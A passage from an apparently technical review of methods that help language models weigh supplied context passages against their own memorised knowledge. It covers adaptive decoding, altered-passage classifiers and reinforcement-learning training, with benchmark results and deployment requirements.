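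The same registered test included 1,000 questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong about 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Pham and Tran conclude that the system helps only when the model knows the subject and the context is unreliable, and they advise against relying on it for medical or legal decisions. Qwen could keep its error rate at or below 5% while answering 93% of the questions with ClashEval's original passages, but only 16% when 10% of the passages were altered.

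### Decoding that can lean either way

Jiang and colleagues, whose formula describes the amplifying methods, also proposed adaptive regime routing (ARR), which can instead shift the output back towards the model's memory. At each token, ARR compares the model's highest next-token probability with the passage to its highest without it. ARR sets τ to 1 + s if the passage raises this probability and to 1 − s otherwise, where s is the Jensen–Shannon divergence rescaled to between 0 and 1.

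In the Paris example, the model's top probability is 95% without the passage and 70% with it, so ARR sets τ to about 0.63 and gives Paris a probability of 64%. But if the false passage had raised Lyon's probability to 99%, ARR would have favored the passage because of the higher confidence, making the error worse. ClashEval's results suggest that models are often more confident with a passage in the prompt, and the percentile correction is meant to remove this imbalance.

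For their benchmark, TriState-Bench, the researchers asked each model about each fact in three wordings. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time and unknown if it failed every time. For each model, they then paired 400 known facts with wrong passages and 400 unknown facts with correct ones. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers. The last column is calculated from these results under the same assumption as the GPT-4o example.

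| Model | Known fact, wrong passage: ordinary | Known fact, wrong passage: ARR | Unknown fact, right passage: ordinary | Unknown fact, right passage: ARR | ARR is better when π is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% | 33.3% | 59.5% | 75.0% | Any value |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 22.5% | 91.3% | 88.0% | Below 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% | 15.8% | 89.5% | 85.8% | Below 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8% | 17.0% | 86.5% | 84.3% | Below 0.87 |

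ARR preserved many right answers that the models would otherwise have lost, but all four models still lost at least two-thirds of their right answers. If half the passages were wrong (π = 0.5), Qwen would score about 51% with ARR, hardly better than always answering from memory. The ability to accept corrections fell by two to four points in three of the four models, although Jiang and colleagues write that the method doesn't sacrifice it. On Natural Questions, where the supplied passages are right, ARR lowered Qwen's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%.

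The researchers also tried fixed values of τ. With τ = 0, Llama 3 kept 92% of its right answers but accepted only 2% of the corrections. With τ = 0.75, it kept 18% and accepted 71%. With τ above 1, some errors were unrelated to trust. Qwen shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Llama 3 turned the one-word answer "Sudan" into a long sentence. Exact matching counts both as wrong, so the low scores of amplifying methods partly reflect damaged wording.

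### Training on false passages

Researchers can also train a model to recognise altered passages. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) added a small classifier to Fusion-in-Decoder, the question-answering model from the earlier experiments with 100 passages. The classifier labelled each passage as original or altered, and they trained the two together using passages with swapped names.

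The model answered questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question. When 35% of the passages were altered, the classifier raised accuracy from 30.6% to 36.4%. When none were altered, accuracy was 63.2% with the classifier and 63.3% without it. When 25% were altered, the classifier caught 65% of the altered passages, and about 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. GPT-3.5 was simply asked to find the altered passages, and only about 32% of those it flagged were altered.

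Giving GPT-3.5 the classifier's verdicts raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 28.6% when 35% of the passages were altered. This was still below the 36.8% it scored without any passages.

The classifier's performance depended on how the researchers had made the errors in its training data. A classifier might learn to spot clumsy name swaps instead of false claims, so they also built MacNoise, a set of false passages written by language models. The classifier had to train on both kinds of error to handle both.

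Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) found that training on one kind of conflict can weaken performance on another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B first on passages that contradict each other and then on passages that contradict the model's memory. It scored 70.8 on the first kind and 77.3 on the second, compared with 78.4 and 74.2 when trained on both at once. The reverse order produced the opposite pattern.

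The model learns from the differences in reward among five attempts at a question, so it learns nothing when all five fail. ReCon monitors which kind of conflict produces the weaker learning signal, then restarts failed attempts of that kind from a point where the model suddenly became less certain. This raised the two scores to 82.0 and 83.0. These scores measure word overlap with the target answer, so they don't show how often the model adopted a false answer.

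### What a deployed system may lack

| Method | Requirements |
|---|---|
| ClashEval's corrections | Two answers per question with token probabilities; for percentiles, a sample of earlier scores as well |
| CAD, AdaCAD and ARR | Token probabilities with and without the passage at every step, and control over which token comes next |
| Pham and Tran's system | About 12 model calls, labelled training questions, an estimate of π, and a subject the model knows |
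| Hong and colleagues' classifier | Passages labelled as original or altered, and a model open to retraining |
| Ma and colleagues' training | Questions with known answers, labels for the kind of conflict, and substantial computing power (eight GPUs in their experiments) |

Many companies use a model through an online service that returns only text, so they can't use the methods that need token probabilities. They can instead prompt the model for its own answer, as Chen and colleagues did with the decomposition prompt they tested on Epi-Scale. But that prompt also contains the passage, which may influence what the model reports as its own knowledge. Asking the question separately, without the passage, avoids this but requires another call to the model.

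Correction methods can also be slow. With Qwen, Pham and Tran's system took 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

Even with full access to the model, an operator may not know π. Pham and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified sources, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones, and leave estimating it from unlabelled questions to future work. Checking a sample of conflicts by hand would give a rough estimate. If the passage was right in 60 out of 100, the standard 95% interval would be about 50% to 70%, which is narrow enough to support using the percentile correction in the GPT-4o example.

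A single estimate can still be wrong for particular subjects. With Qwen and correct context, Pham and Tran's system scored 16 points lower than the plain reader on GRACE questions about organisations, including who owns or runs them. Such facts change, and the system sometimes used an outdated memorised answer instead of a current record.
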